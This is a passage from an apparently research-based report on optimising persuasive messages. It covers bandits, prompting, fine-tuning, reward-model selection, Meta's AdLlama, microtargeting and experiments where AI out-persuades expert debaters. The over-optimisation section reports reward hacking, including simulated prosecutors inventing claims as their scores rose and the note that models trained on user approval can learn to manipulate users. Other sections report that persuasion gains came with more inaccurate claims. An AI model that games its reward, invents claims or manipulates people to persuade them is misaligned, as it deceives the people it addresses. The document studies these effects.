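| Preference optimisation | Pairs of messages, one more successful than the other | The writing model |
| Selection by a reward model | New drafts, scored by a model trained on past responses | Which draft the sender uses |
| Reinforcement learning | The writing model's own drafts and their scores | The writing model |

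The stronger methods can produce messages that nobody has thought of, but they depend more on a model being right, and in experiments they don't always outperform the weaker methods.

### A/B tests and bandits

An A/B test can only find the best of the messages the sender tests, and it needs a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 3.1% to 3.3%, a sender has to show each version to about 120,000 people. Until the test ends, half the audience gets the worse version. Stopping as soon as one version is ahead is unreliable, because the click rates of two equally good versions will often differ for a while by chance.

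A bandit algorithm wastes fewer messages by gradually shifting people to the version that is doing better. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines has to decide how long to try each one. Thompson sampling, a common type of bandit, works like this for a charity with two letters:

1. For each letter, work out a range of plausible donation rates from the results so far.
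2. Draw one rate at random from each range, with likelier rates coming up more often.
3. Send the next supporter the letter with the higher draw.
4. Record the response, update that letter's range and repeat.

If letter A has brought 14 gifts from 100 supporters and letter B has brought 9 from 100, A wins the draw about 86% of the time. The remaining supporters still get B, because its poor start may have been bad luck.

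Bandits work badly when responses are slow. A charity that waits three weeks for donations will have posted most of its letters before the algorithm learns anything. Bandits also leave misleading records. Suppose two letters, A and B, are equally good, and 10% of recipients give in November and 20% in December. The charity sends 500 of each in November, A does better by chance, and the algorithm sends 900 of A and 100 of B in December. Over both months, A's donation rate is 16.4% and B's is 11.7%, only because a larger share of A's letters went out in December. The charity has to compare the letters within each month to see that they are equal.

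### Prompting

Language models can supply new candidate messages, and the simplest way to change what they write is to change the prompt. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested prompting and several kinds of training. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

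GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The most effective, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

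Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, seems to explain much of this. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 percentage points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the other prompts. Across all the experimental conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion.

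The correlation between claim density and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but with so few prompts the uncertainty interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The correlation also doesn't prove that the claims themselves change people's minds, because the experiment randomised the prompts, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a reply's tone or length.

### Imitation and preference optimisation

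A prompt can only draw on abilities and tendencies a model already has. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to predict text, can change both. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several forms of post-training designed to make a model more persuasive.

The simplest way to train a model to persuade is supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate successful examples. In one study, researchers trained two open models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to reproduce the persuader's side of about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. One likely reason is that a conversation can succeed because of the person being persuaded. Someone who was already wavering may move 30 points whatever the model writes, and fine-tuning then trains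 the model to copy messages that didn't cause the change.

In October 2026, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, reported that imitation did help. They gave 835 Americans short texts on ten political issues and measured their opinions before and after each one. Some of the texts came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at three stages of training:

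1. The team trained the model on conspiracy websites. Other developers had already removed most of its tendency to refuse requests, but it still refused to write persuasively until this stage.
2. It then learned to imitate persuasive arguments from a dataset published by Anthropic.
3. Finally, it went through preference optimisation, which uses pairs of arguments for the same claim and trains the model to make the more persuasive one relatively more likely.

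| Source of the text | Average opinion change (study's own scale) |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model after stage 1 | 0.103 |
| Model after stage 2 | 0.178 |
| Model after stage 3 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitation added 0.30 standard deviations, while preference optimisation added only 0.03.

The two studies probably got different results on imitation because Hackenburg's models could already hold a conversation and were prompted to persuade, whereas Dalmiere's model had just been trained to write like a conspiracy website. Examples of well-made arguments could therefore improve Dalmiere's model more.

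The result for preference optimisation is weak evidence that the method fails. The preference pairs came from the same dataset as the imitation stage, so they contained little new information. The study also had only about 175 people per group, so the true gain could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations. A gain of 2 percentage points would typically be about 0.08 standard deviations, which is far too small for this study to detect.

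The GPT-4 result is another reason for caution. GPT-4's texts were personalised and meant to persuade, but they moved people no more than neutral texts did. In Hackenburg's first experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o's written messages moved people by about 7 percentage points. The GPT-4 study was also not preregistered.

### Choosing replies with a reward model

A reward model scores candidate messages by their expected effect on the target metric. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from a conversation up to any point, how far the person's opinion would move. They left the model that wrote the messages unchanged. At each turn, it drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

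Using a reward model to select each reply added 2.3 percentage points (pp) to the open models' persuasive effect. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's effect from about 6 pp to 9 pp, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model that small can run on a laptop, so a sender can get frontier-level persuasion without a frontier model, but needs data for the reward model and has to generate a dozen drafts for every reply.

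Models that large companies had already post-trained gained much less. They did not improve in the second experiment and improved by 0.8 pp in the third, where the reward model chose among 20 replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose between. That fits the earlier formula, in which the gain from selection is proportional to the spread of the candidates' effects. The researchers also expect selection to work better among replies written with different prompts.

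Claim density explains less of the gain from the reward model than of the gain from prompts. The reward model raised the open models' output by 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 percentage points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points, or a seventh of the actual gain, so the reward model probably also rewarded other qualities of a good reply.

### Model size and personal information

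Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them adding about 1.6 percentage points. But post-training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 percentage points, although the two are thought to be the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size and persuasiveness were not reliably related.

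Personalisation added much less, an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it in the prompt. Others were trained on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further facts, such as age and political party. In some conditions, the reward model also used the same facts to choose replies.

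### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings of a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the methods that increased persuasion tended to lower this share.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
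|---|---|---|
| Reward model (open models) | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Imitation (open models) | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +4.9 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |

With the information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.

Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the language model, prompt, training and personalisation used. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

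The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the conversations were persuasive. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter model to use made-up information, it didn't become more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. If so, a sender could replace the false claims with true ones without losing much persuasiveness.

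### Reinforcement learning on advertising results

Selecting messages with a reward model discards most of the drafts. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to train the writing model to write high-scoring messages more often. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text.

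The reward model's training data came from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts with the same picture and targeting. Meta formed about 7 million pairs of such texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as the winner. The reward model gives each text y, written for the prompt x, a score r(x, y), and the probability that the first text in a pair wins is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))\big)}$$

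This has the same form as the rule for choosing between two options in learning models. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as probable as possible.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner only 57% of the time, partly because the measured click rates were noisy. Each text had at least 2,000 views, but at 2,000 views and a click rate of 3%, chance typically shifts the measured rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so some of the "winners" were not really better. The viewers may also have differed, because Meta's delivery system favours versions that perform well and doesn't have to show each version to similar people. A weak reward model can still be useful in training, which averages its scores over a huge number of drafts.

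Meta then repeatedly had the writing model draft texts, scored them and adjusted the model to increase the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)$$

KL measures how far the model's writing has moved from the starting model's, which was trained to imitate curated advertisements. The last term penalises long texts, because the model otherwise tended to write too much. α and β set the strength of the two penalties.

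In a ten-week live test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from under 1% to 13%, so it is fairly clear that AdLlama raised the click rate, but not by how much.

Better wording may not account for all of that increase. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use, and those with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements. This gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from, which could raise click rates even if the average text were no better. The test also didn't compare AdLlama with human writers working alone.

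### Over-optimisation

During AdLlama's training, the reward model's score kept rising, but after a certain point the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. This is over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in which the score improves while the real effect stalls or falls.

A reward model's score is the real effect plus an error, so picking the highest-scoring draft favours drafts with large real effects but also drafts whose scores are too high. With 12 ordinary drafts, the winner mostly just does less well than its score suggests. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it can lead to texts unlike any in the training data, where the errors can be much larger.

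Suppose a charity's past letters contained either no urgent phrases or one, and those with one raised donations by 1.5 percentage points more. A reward model trained on these letters might predict that every additional urgent phrase adds another 1.5 points, even though readers get tired of them.

| Urgent phrases | Predicted gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 pp | 0 pp |
| 1 | 1.5 pp | 1.5 pp |
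| 2 | 3.0 pp | 2.0 pp |
| 3 | 4.5 pp | 1.5 pp |
| 4 | 6.0 pp | 0 pp |
| 5 | 7.5 pp | −2.5 pp |

The reward model scores every letter in its training data correctly. A little optimisation helps because two phrases are better than one, but continuing to optimise the writing model for the score will do harm from the fifth phrase on.

Simulated receivers create the same risk. Wei and colleagues trained two small models as prosecutors. Before training, the models raised a sceptical simulated juror's belief by 0.49 and 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86, out of a possible 0.9. Over the same period, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The scores don't measure how many of these claims a human juror would have believed. Models trained on the approval of real users can learn to manipulate them for similar reasons.

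The KL penalty reduces over-optimisation by keeping the model close to its original writing. Jiang and colleagues also saved copies of AdLlama during training and chose among them using a small number of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data. The second reward model can help reveal errors peculiar to the first, but both were trained on Facebook clicks and may share other errors. The live test was a stronger check because it measured what people did.

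Even a live test can't make up for a badly chosen metric. Jiang and colleagues use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are rarer and therefore noisier to measure. Messages trained with a perfect reward model for clicks would get real clicks, but perhaps from people who were never going to buy anything.

### Automated advertising

By late 2026, Meta had automated most of the work between setting a goal and buying the advertisement. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes a set of tools that take an objective, a budget, a country, and material such as text and pictures from the advertiser, then decide who sees which version, where and at what price. While a page loads, one model narrows tens of millions of possible advertisements to thousands, and another ranks them. The automated audience setting treats most of the advertiser's targeting choices as suggestions, with location and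 minimum age as the main firm limits. Ruling out even one placement, such as Messenger, removes the whole campaign's fully automated status.

Meta adopted this design partly because it lost data in 2021, when Apple removed most of the identifiers Meta had used to follow people from an advertisement to a purchase. Filling the gap with predictions took more data than any single advertiser had. When Meta launched the automated shopping campaigns in 2022, it reported that they cut the cost per purchase by 12% across 15 A/B tests. By late 2025, its automated advertising tools were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of over $60 billion, according to Marketing Dive.

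Automation has since spread further into writing and producing ads. In June 2026, Meta announced a suite of AI tools that requires only context and guidance from advertisers (Hale, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, 2026). In October, it presented AI agents that create and optimise campaigns (Engage, *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager*, 2026). MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a tool that makes several versions of a video by changing its length, captions or final scene.

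Advertisers still have some control over who sees their ads. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers creative targeting for ads*, reports a new feature that lets outside platforms set age ranges and gender for different parts of a campaign. But a charity that compares the click rates of two versions of an ad inside an automated campaign is not running an A/B test, because the system may have shown each version to different kinds of people.

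Under terms that took effect on 30 October 2026, advertisers are also solely responsible for changes that Meta's AI makes to their advertisements, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026). For example, a charity would be responsible for a false claim that the AI added to its appeal.

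## Tailoring messages to individuals

Tailoring means sending people different messages based on what the sender knows about them. Automated advertising systems already decide who sees which version of an advertisement. Tailoring only helps if people differ in which message works best on them. If the same letter works best on all of a charity's supporters, the charity should send everyone that letter, even if some supporters are easier to persuade than others.

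### What senders tailor, and from which data

| What changes | Example | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Wells for one supporter, schools for another | Past gifts |
| Argument | An answer to a person's own reason for not giving | What the person has written |
| Values | Fairness for one reader, loyalty for another | Political views |
| Tone | Lively or quiet wording | Personality, often inferred from online behaviour |
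| Timing | A letter just after payday | Records of past activity |

Programmes that help people stop smoking can use minute-by-minute data from phones and wearable sensors to decide when to send a message as well as what to put in it, according to Han and colleagues. A language model can also easily change a message's tone, but this may affect only how people feel. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes conversations about charitable giving in which emotional language and the chatbot's apparent personality changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

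### The gain from tailoring

Let τ_m(x) be the average effect of message m on people with characteristics x. The gain from tailoring is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on people like them, minus the average effect of the best single message:

$$G = E\big[\max_m \tau_m(X)\big] - \max_m E\big[\tau_m(X)\big]$$

Suppose an audience consists of two equally large groups.

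| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 4 pp | 2 pp | 3 pp |
| Message B for everyone | 2 pp | 3 pp | 2.5 pp |
| A for group 1, B for group 2 | 4 pp | 3 pp | 3.5 pp |

The best single message is A, and perfect tailoring beats it by 0.5 pp. If the sender misclassifies 20% of each group, group 1 moves by 3.6 pp on average and group 2 by 2.8 pp. The overall average is then 3.2 pp, and the gain over sending everyone A falls to 0.2 pp. At an error rate of one third, the average is 3 pp and the gain disappears. At higher error rates, tailoring does worse than sending everyone A.

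A sender that knows how often it makes mistakes can avoid that loss. In this example, it should send A unless it is more than two-thirds sure that a person belongs to group 2.

### Personality-matched advertising

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test of psychological targeting. Facebook didn't let advertisers choose people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by their Likes instead. In a database of users who had taken a personality test, people who liked "Stargate", for example, tended to be introverted. The researchers then showed advertisements for a beauty retailer to introverted and extraverted women, and advertisements for a crossword app to people high and low in openness (a preference for novelty over convention).

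Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one. That is about 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10. Matching did not affect how often they clicked.

A retailer that doesn't tailor its advertisements would send everyone the version that does best overall, rather than deliberately sending people mismatched ones. The campaign's own figures allow a comparison between tailored advertisements and that single best version.

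| Purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached | Matching advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted women (beauty) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women (beauty) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (crosswords) | 956 | 415 |
| High openness (crosswords) | 478 | 537 |

If the two groups of women were equally large, sending everyone the introverts' advertisements would bring 13.6 purchases per 100,000, and tailoring would bring 15.1, a gain of 11% rather than 54%. That gain depends on extraverts having made 117 purchases with one set of advertisements and 90 with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the low-openness advertisement did best with both groups, so tailoring gained nothing.

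The campaigns were also not true A/B tests, because Facebook's delivery system chose which members of each audience saw the ads. One version of the crossword campaign reached 8,926 people, while another reached 29,277. Matz and colleagues argue that their results are, if anything, conservative, because they inferred each person's personality from a single Like. That is a fair reply to doubts about the data, but it doesn't address how Facebook selected the viewers.

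Language models can now write the matched messages. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, each standard deviation increase in a participant's liberalism was associated with about $2 more, out of $100, for a politician whose ChatGPT-written messages were liberal instead of conservative. The experiment again compared matched messages with mismatched ones.

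*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found small but consistent advantages for personality-matched political advertisements in four studies, and estimates that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. It counts people as persuaded if they rate an advertisement's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale, which does not show that the advertisement would change their vote. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies and found that they did not remove the advantage of matched advertisements.

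### Political microtargeting

Microtargeting is tailoring based on detailed data about small groups or individuals. Ben Tappin and colleagues compared it with the right alternative, the best single message, in experiments described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first showed over 23,000 Americans video advertisements about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and measured which ones worked on whom. They then randomly assigned over 5,000 new participants to receive the best advertisement overall, a random one, one that a model trained on the first phase had picked for them, or only basic information.

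The targeted advertisements were 70% more effective than the best single one. This gain is large compared with the 17% from perfect tailoring in the example with two groups, so the most effective advertisement must have varied considerably from person to person. Yet targeting by one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as targeting by up to four.

The advantage of targeting also varied. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In a second experiment, where the campaign could choose a different issue for each person, targeting did no better than showing everyone the same well-tested advertisement.

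A language model can skip the first phase and guess from a profile what will persuade somebody. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, with over 8,000 people and four issues, including NATO and digital privacy. GPT-4 wrote messages on the spot using up to ten facts about the reader, such as age, occupation and party. These messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and GPT-4's untargeted messages moved them by 6.20, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gilbert + Tobin reports that messages written for the wrong kind of person were about half as effective as the untargeted ones.

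*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no clear advantage for microtargeted messages over a single generic one.

Wrong guesses about the recipient also seem to make charity appeals less effective. In two studies of AI-written donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), falsely personalised appeals consistently did worst. Correctly personalised ones beat generic appeals in one study but not in the other.

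The most likely reason for the gap between Tappin's result and GPT-4's is that Tappin's model had measurements of how thousands of people responded to each advertisement, while GPT-4 had only a description of the reader and its own assumptions about what such people like. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* describes a similar problem among human campaigners, who find it hard to set aside their own reaction to an advertisement when they judge how it will affect people unlike themselves.

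### The debate trial

Unlike a static message, an opponent in a debate can adjust to the person they are trying to persuade. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another person for ten-minute debates on subjects such as school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Half the opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

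| Opponent | Odds of higher agreement with the opponent, compared with an uninformed human |
|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% |

The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an 81.2% rise in the odds is a smaller rise in the probability. Researchers sometimes misread this figure. Dalmiere and colleagues, for example, cite it as the effect of personalisation, but it compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it also includes the effect of replacing the human with GPT-4. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219, the odds ratio for GPT-4 without the data, gives 1.487, so the personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%.

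The original article reported that difference as significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, recalculated the P value as 0.07, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The trial therefore can't establish that personalisation helped. It can't rule out a large benefit either, because there were only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and access to data. The arguments themselves provide little further evidence, since GPT-4's writing was similar with and without the data on measures such as length, tone and analytical language.

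The far larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a more precise estimate, at least for political conversations. They found an average gain of 0.43 pp, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64 pp, so the benefit is probably real but small.

### Answering what a person has said

Conversation reveals a person's own reasons, which no profile contains. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Participants described the claim they believed, and an AI then fact-checked it in conversation. One version tailored the information to the claim, and another also appealed to the participant's values.

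Both versions reduced confidence in the claims more than a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was false. The two versions did not differ significantly in effect. People with the strongest beliefs changed the most.

When the AI responded to a person's own claim, also fitting the argument to their values made no detectable difference. But the experiment didn't test giving everyone the same detailed fact-check, so its results can't separate the effect of answering the individual from the effect of the facts.

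Tailoring can also hinder persuasion. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. Participants read the experts' recommendation, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the recommendation, using the same prepared points for everyone. Some assistants said they would explain things through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies from that field. Some added praise and emojis.

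The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either analogies or warmth reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts, but adding both roughly restored it. People's final decisions didn't differ detectably between the versions. Perhaps an analogy from someone's own work, such as plumbing, distracts them when they want to know about flood barriers.

### Assistants with long memory

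A profile can be out of date, and a single conversation provides limited information about a person. An assistant with memory of earlier conversations can keep adding to that information.

*MERIT* (2026) proposes a design for persuading the same user over several years. After each conversation, the system updates four kinds of memory:

- what the two discussed
- how trusting and receptive the user currently seems
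- which strategies the system tried and how they turned out
- what concessions came up in the negotiation

For a charity, the third memory might record that a matching gift worked in spring and an urgent appeal failed in autumn. The fourth might record that the supporter refused £20 a month but agreed to £5. A separate library of experience helps the system apply what it learned from earlier conversations to new ones.

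The best evidence on how people respond to a model's memory of them comes from an experiment on advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a Google model on five consecutive days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations. The second group's model received a summary of their answers to a questionnaire that typically took 26 minutes. The third group's model received no information about them.

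People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the model or think it more competent or useful. Those ratings rose over the five days in all three groups. After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less willing to take the model's advice than the control group (by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations), but the gap narrowed later. The memory model had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise must have made people less willing, rather than anything it knew about them.

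Memory may have had two effects useful to a persuader. In a separate task, people who had used the memory model accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than the control group, but no more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal information also grew faster. Both effects were small and came from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the number of tests, so they need to be replicated. The model also wasn't set up to steer anyone towards a goal, so a system like MERIT could have stronger effects.

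### Why results conflict

The findings conflict partly because studies use different comparisons and outcome measures. Tailoring appears much more effective than a mismatched message, but its advantage is much smaller over the single message that works best across the whole audience. The benefit also appears larger when studies use ratings of an advertisement instead of measured changes of opinion.

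The data are often poor as well. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to a trait shouldn't help if the person doesn't care about that trait. For example, a 52-year-old man may not think of himself in terms of his age and sex when he reads about NATO.

People may also respond too similarly. Harukawa (2021) cites a large study of American presidential advertisements which found small average effects and so little variation between people that targeting had little to work with. A simple bound shows why this matters. Suppose each person's response to a message is its average effect plus a personal deviation, and these deviations have standard deviation d. If a model's predictions of the deviations have correlation r with the truth, the gain from tailoring with k messages is at most about

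$$r \, d \, e(k)$$

where e(k) is again the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. With ten messages and d = 1 pp, the gain is at most 0.3 pp at r = 0.2 and 1.1 pp at r = 0.7. If d is only 0.3 pp, even r = 0.7 gains no more than about 0.3 pp.

In a conversation, a model can tailor its replies to a person without having a profile of them. Someone who worries about the cost of a policy will usually bring it up, and the model can respond to that concern. The "non-personalised" condition in a conversation experiment therefore already includes a good deal of tailoring, so giving the model a list of demographic facts adds little.

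### Whether richer data will help

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested one model with one way of prompting it, and suggest in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their findings may be "a lower bound" on what language models can do with personal data. Richer data sometimes improve predictions, as smokers' earlier ratings did for Han and colleagues' digital twins.

Language models can also raise d by writing messages that would make sense to only one person. A letter mentioning the hospital that treated a supporter's daughter may matter a great deal to that supporter and to hardly anyone else. GPT-4 received ten facts about its readers, but none would have allowed it to write such a letter. Because a model can write each version for almost nothing, even a small gain may be worth having.

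However, several studies have found little or no benefit from more data about people. Tappin's team found no benefit from tailoring messages to a second, third or fourth characteristic. Hackenburg's team gained little even from using people's stated reasons, and long questionnaires were of little help to Akbulut's assistants.

Learning what works on one person from their past responses is also slow. If a supporter says yes to 14% of one kind of appeal and 12% of another, a charity would have to send them about 4,400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Any system that learns faster has to use data from people who seem similar, so it can again put people in the wrong group.

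Richer data will probably help most where people differ a lot and the sender quickly learns how they responded, such as when choosing which product to show a shopper. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook can see whether somebody bought a widget, while a campaign rarely gets reliable information about how somebody voted.

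## Measured effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and actions

Language models can persuade people quite well, and facts about the person being persuaded add little to their persuasiveness. Studies up to early 2025 found that models were, on average, about as persuasive as humans doing the same task, but experiments published in 2026 found them much more persuasive than humans in typed conversation.

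### Early comparisons with people

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that pooled the results of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and people were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. Huang and Wang published the meta-analysis in 2023, so most of the experiments predate ChatGPT.

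*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 direct comparisons between language models and people, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The search covered papers from 2023 to May 2025. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

The results varied much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find out why, and its estimates suggested that conversations were more persuasive than single messages. But this is weak evidence, because the model estimated six numbers from 12 results and also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single static message, and GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote the messages in five of those.

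One of the seven studies had already suggested the opposite. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while a chat partner tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

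| Quiz takers who gave the answer the persuader wanted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Participants were randomly assigned a persuader. Many would have answered correctly anyway, so the differences between the columns matter more than the percentages. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues link this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable.

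Later experiments used stronger models, let them converse, and told them to rely on facts. They also set them against much better human persuaders.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people whom AI or human persuaders tried to influence. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

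| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers with no preparation | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
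| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in major international contests; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues for everyone. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 percentage points.

A few people could have been as persuasive as the AI even though the average person was not, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The most persuasive person had an effect of 9.9 percentage points, 4 points less than the AI. Of the people who initially disagreed with the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

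The human persuaders' choice of approach does not seem to explain the AI's lead. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6 percentage points.

For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 percentage points more persuasive.

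### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The second experiment therefore included an AI restricted to roughly the debaters' speed and length, using the daily adjustments to its prompt described earlier. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

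The restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had already linked claim density to persuasion when they compared prompts, and this experiment found the same link among both humans and AI. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

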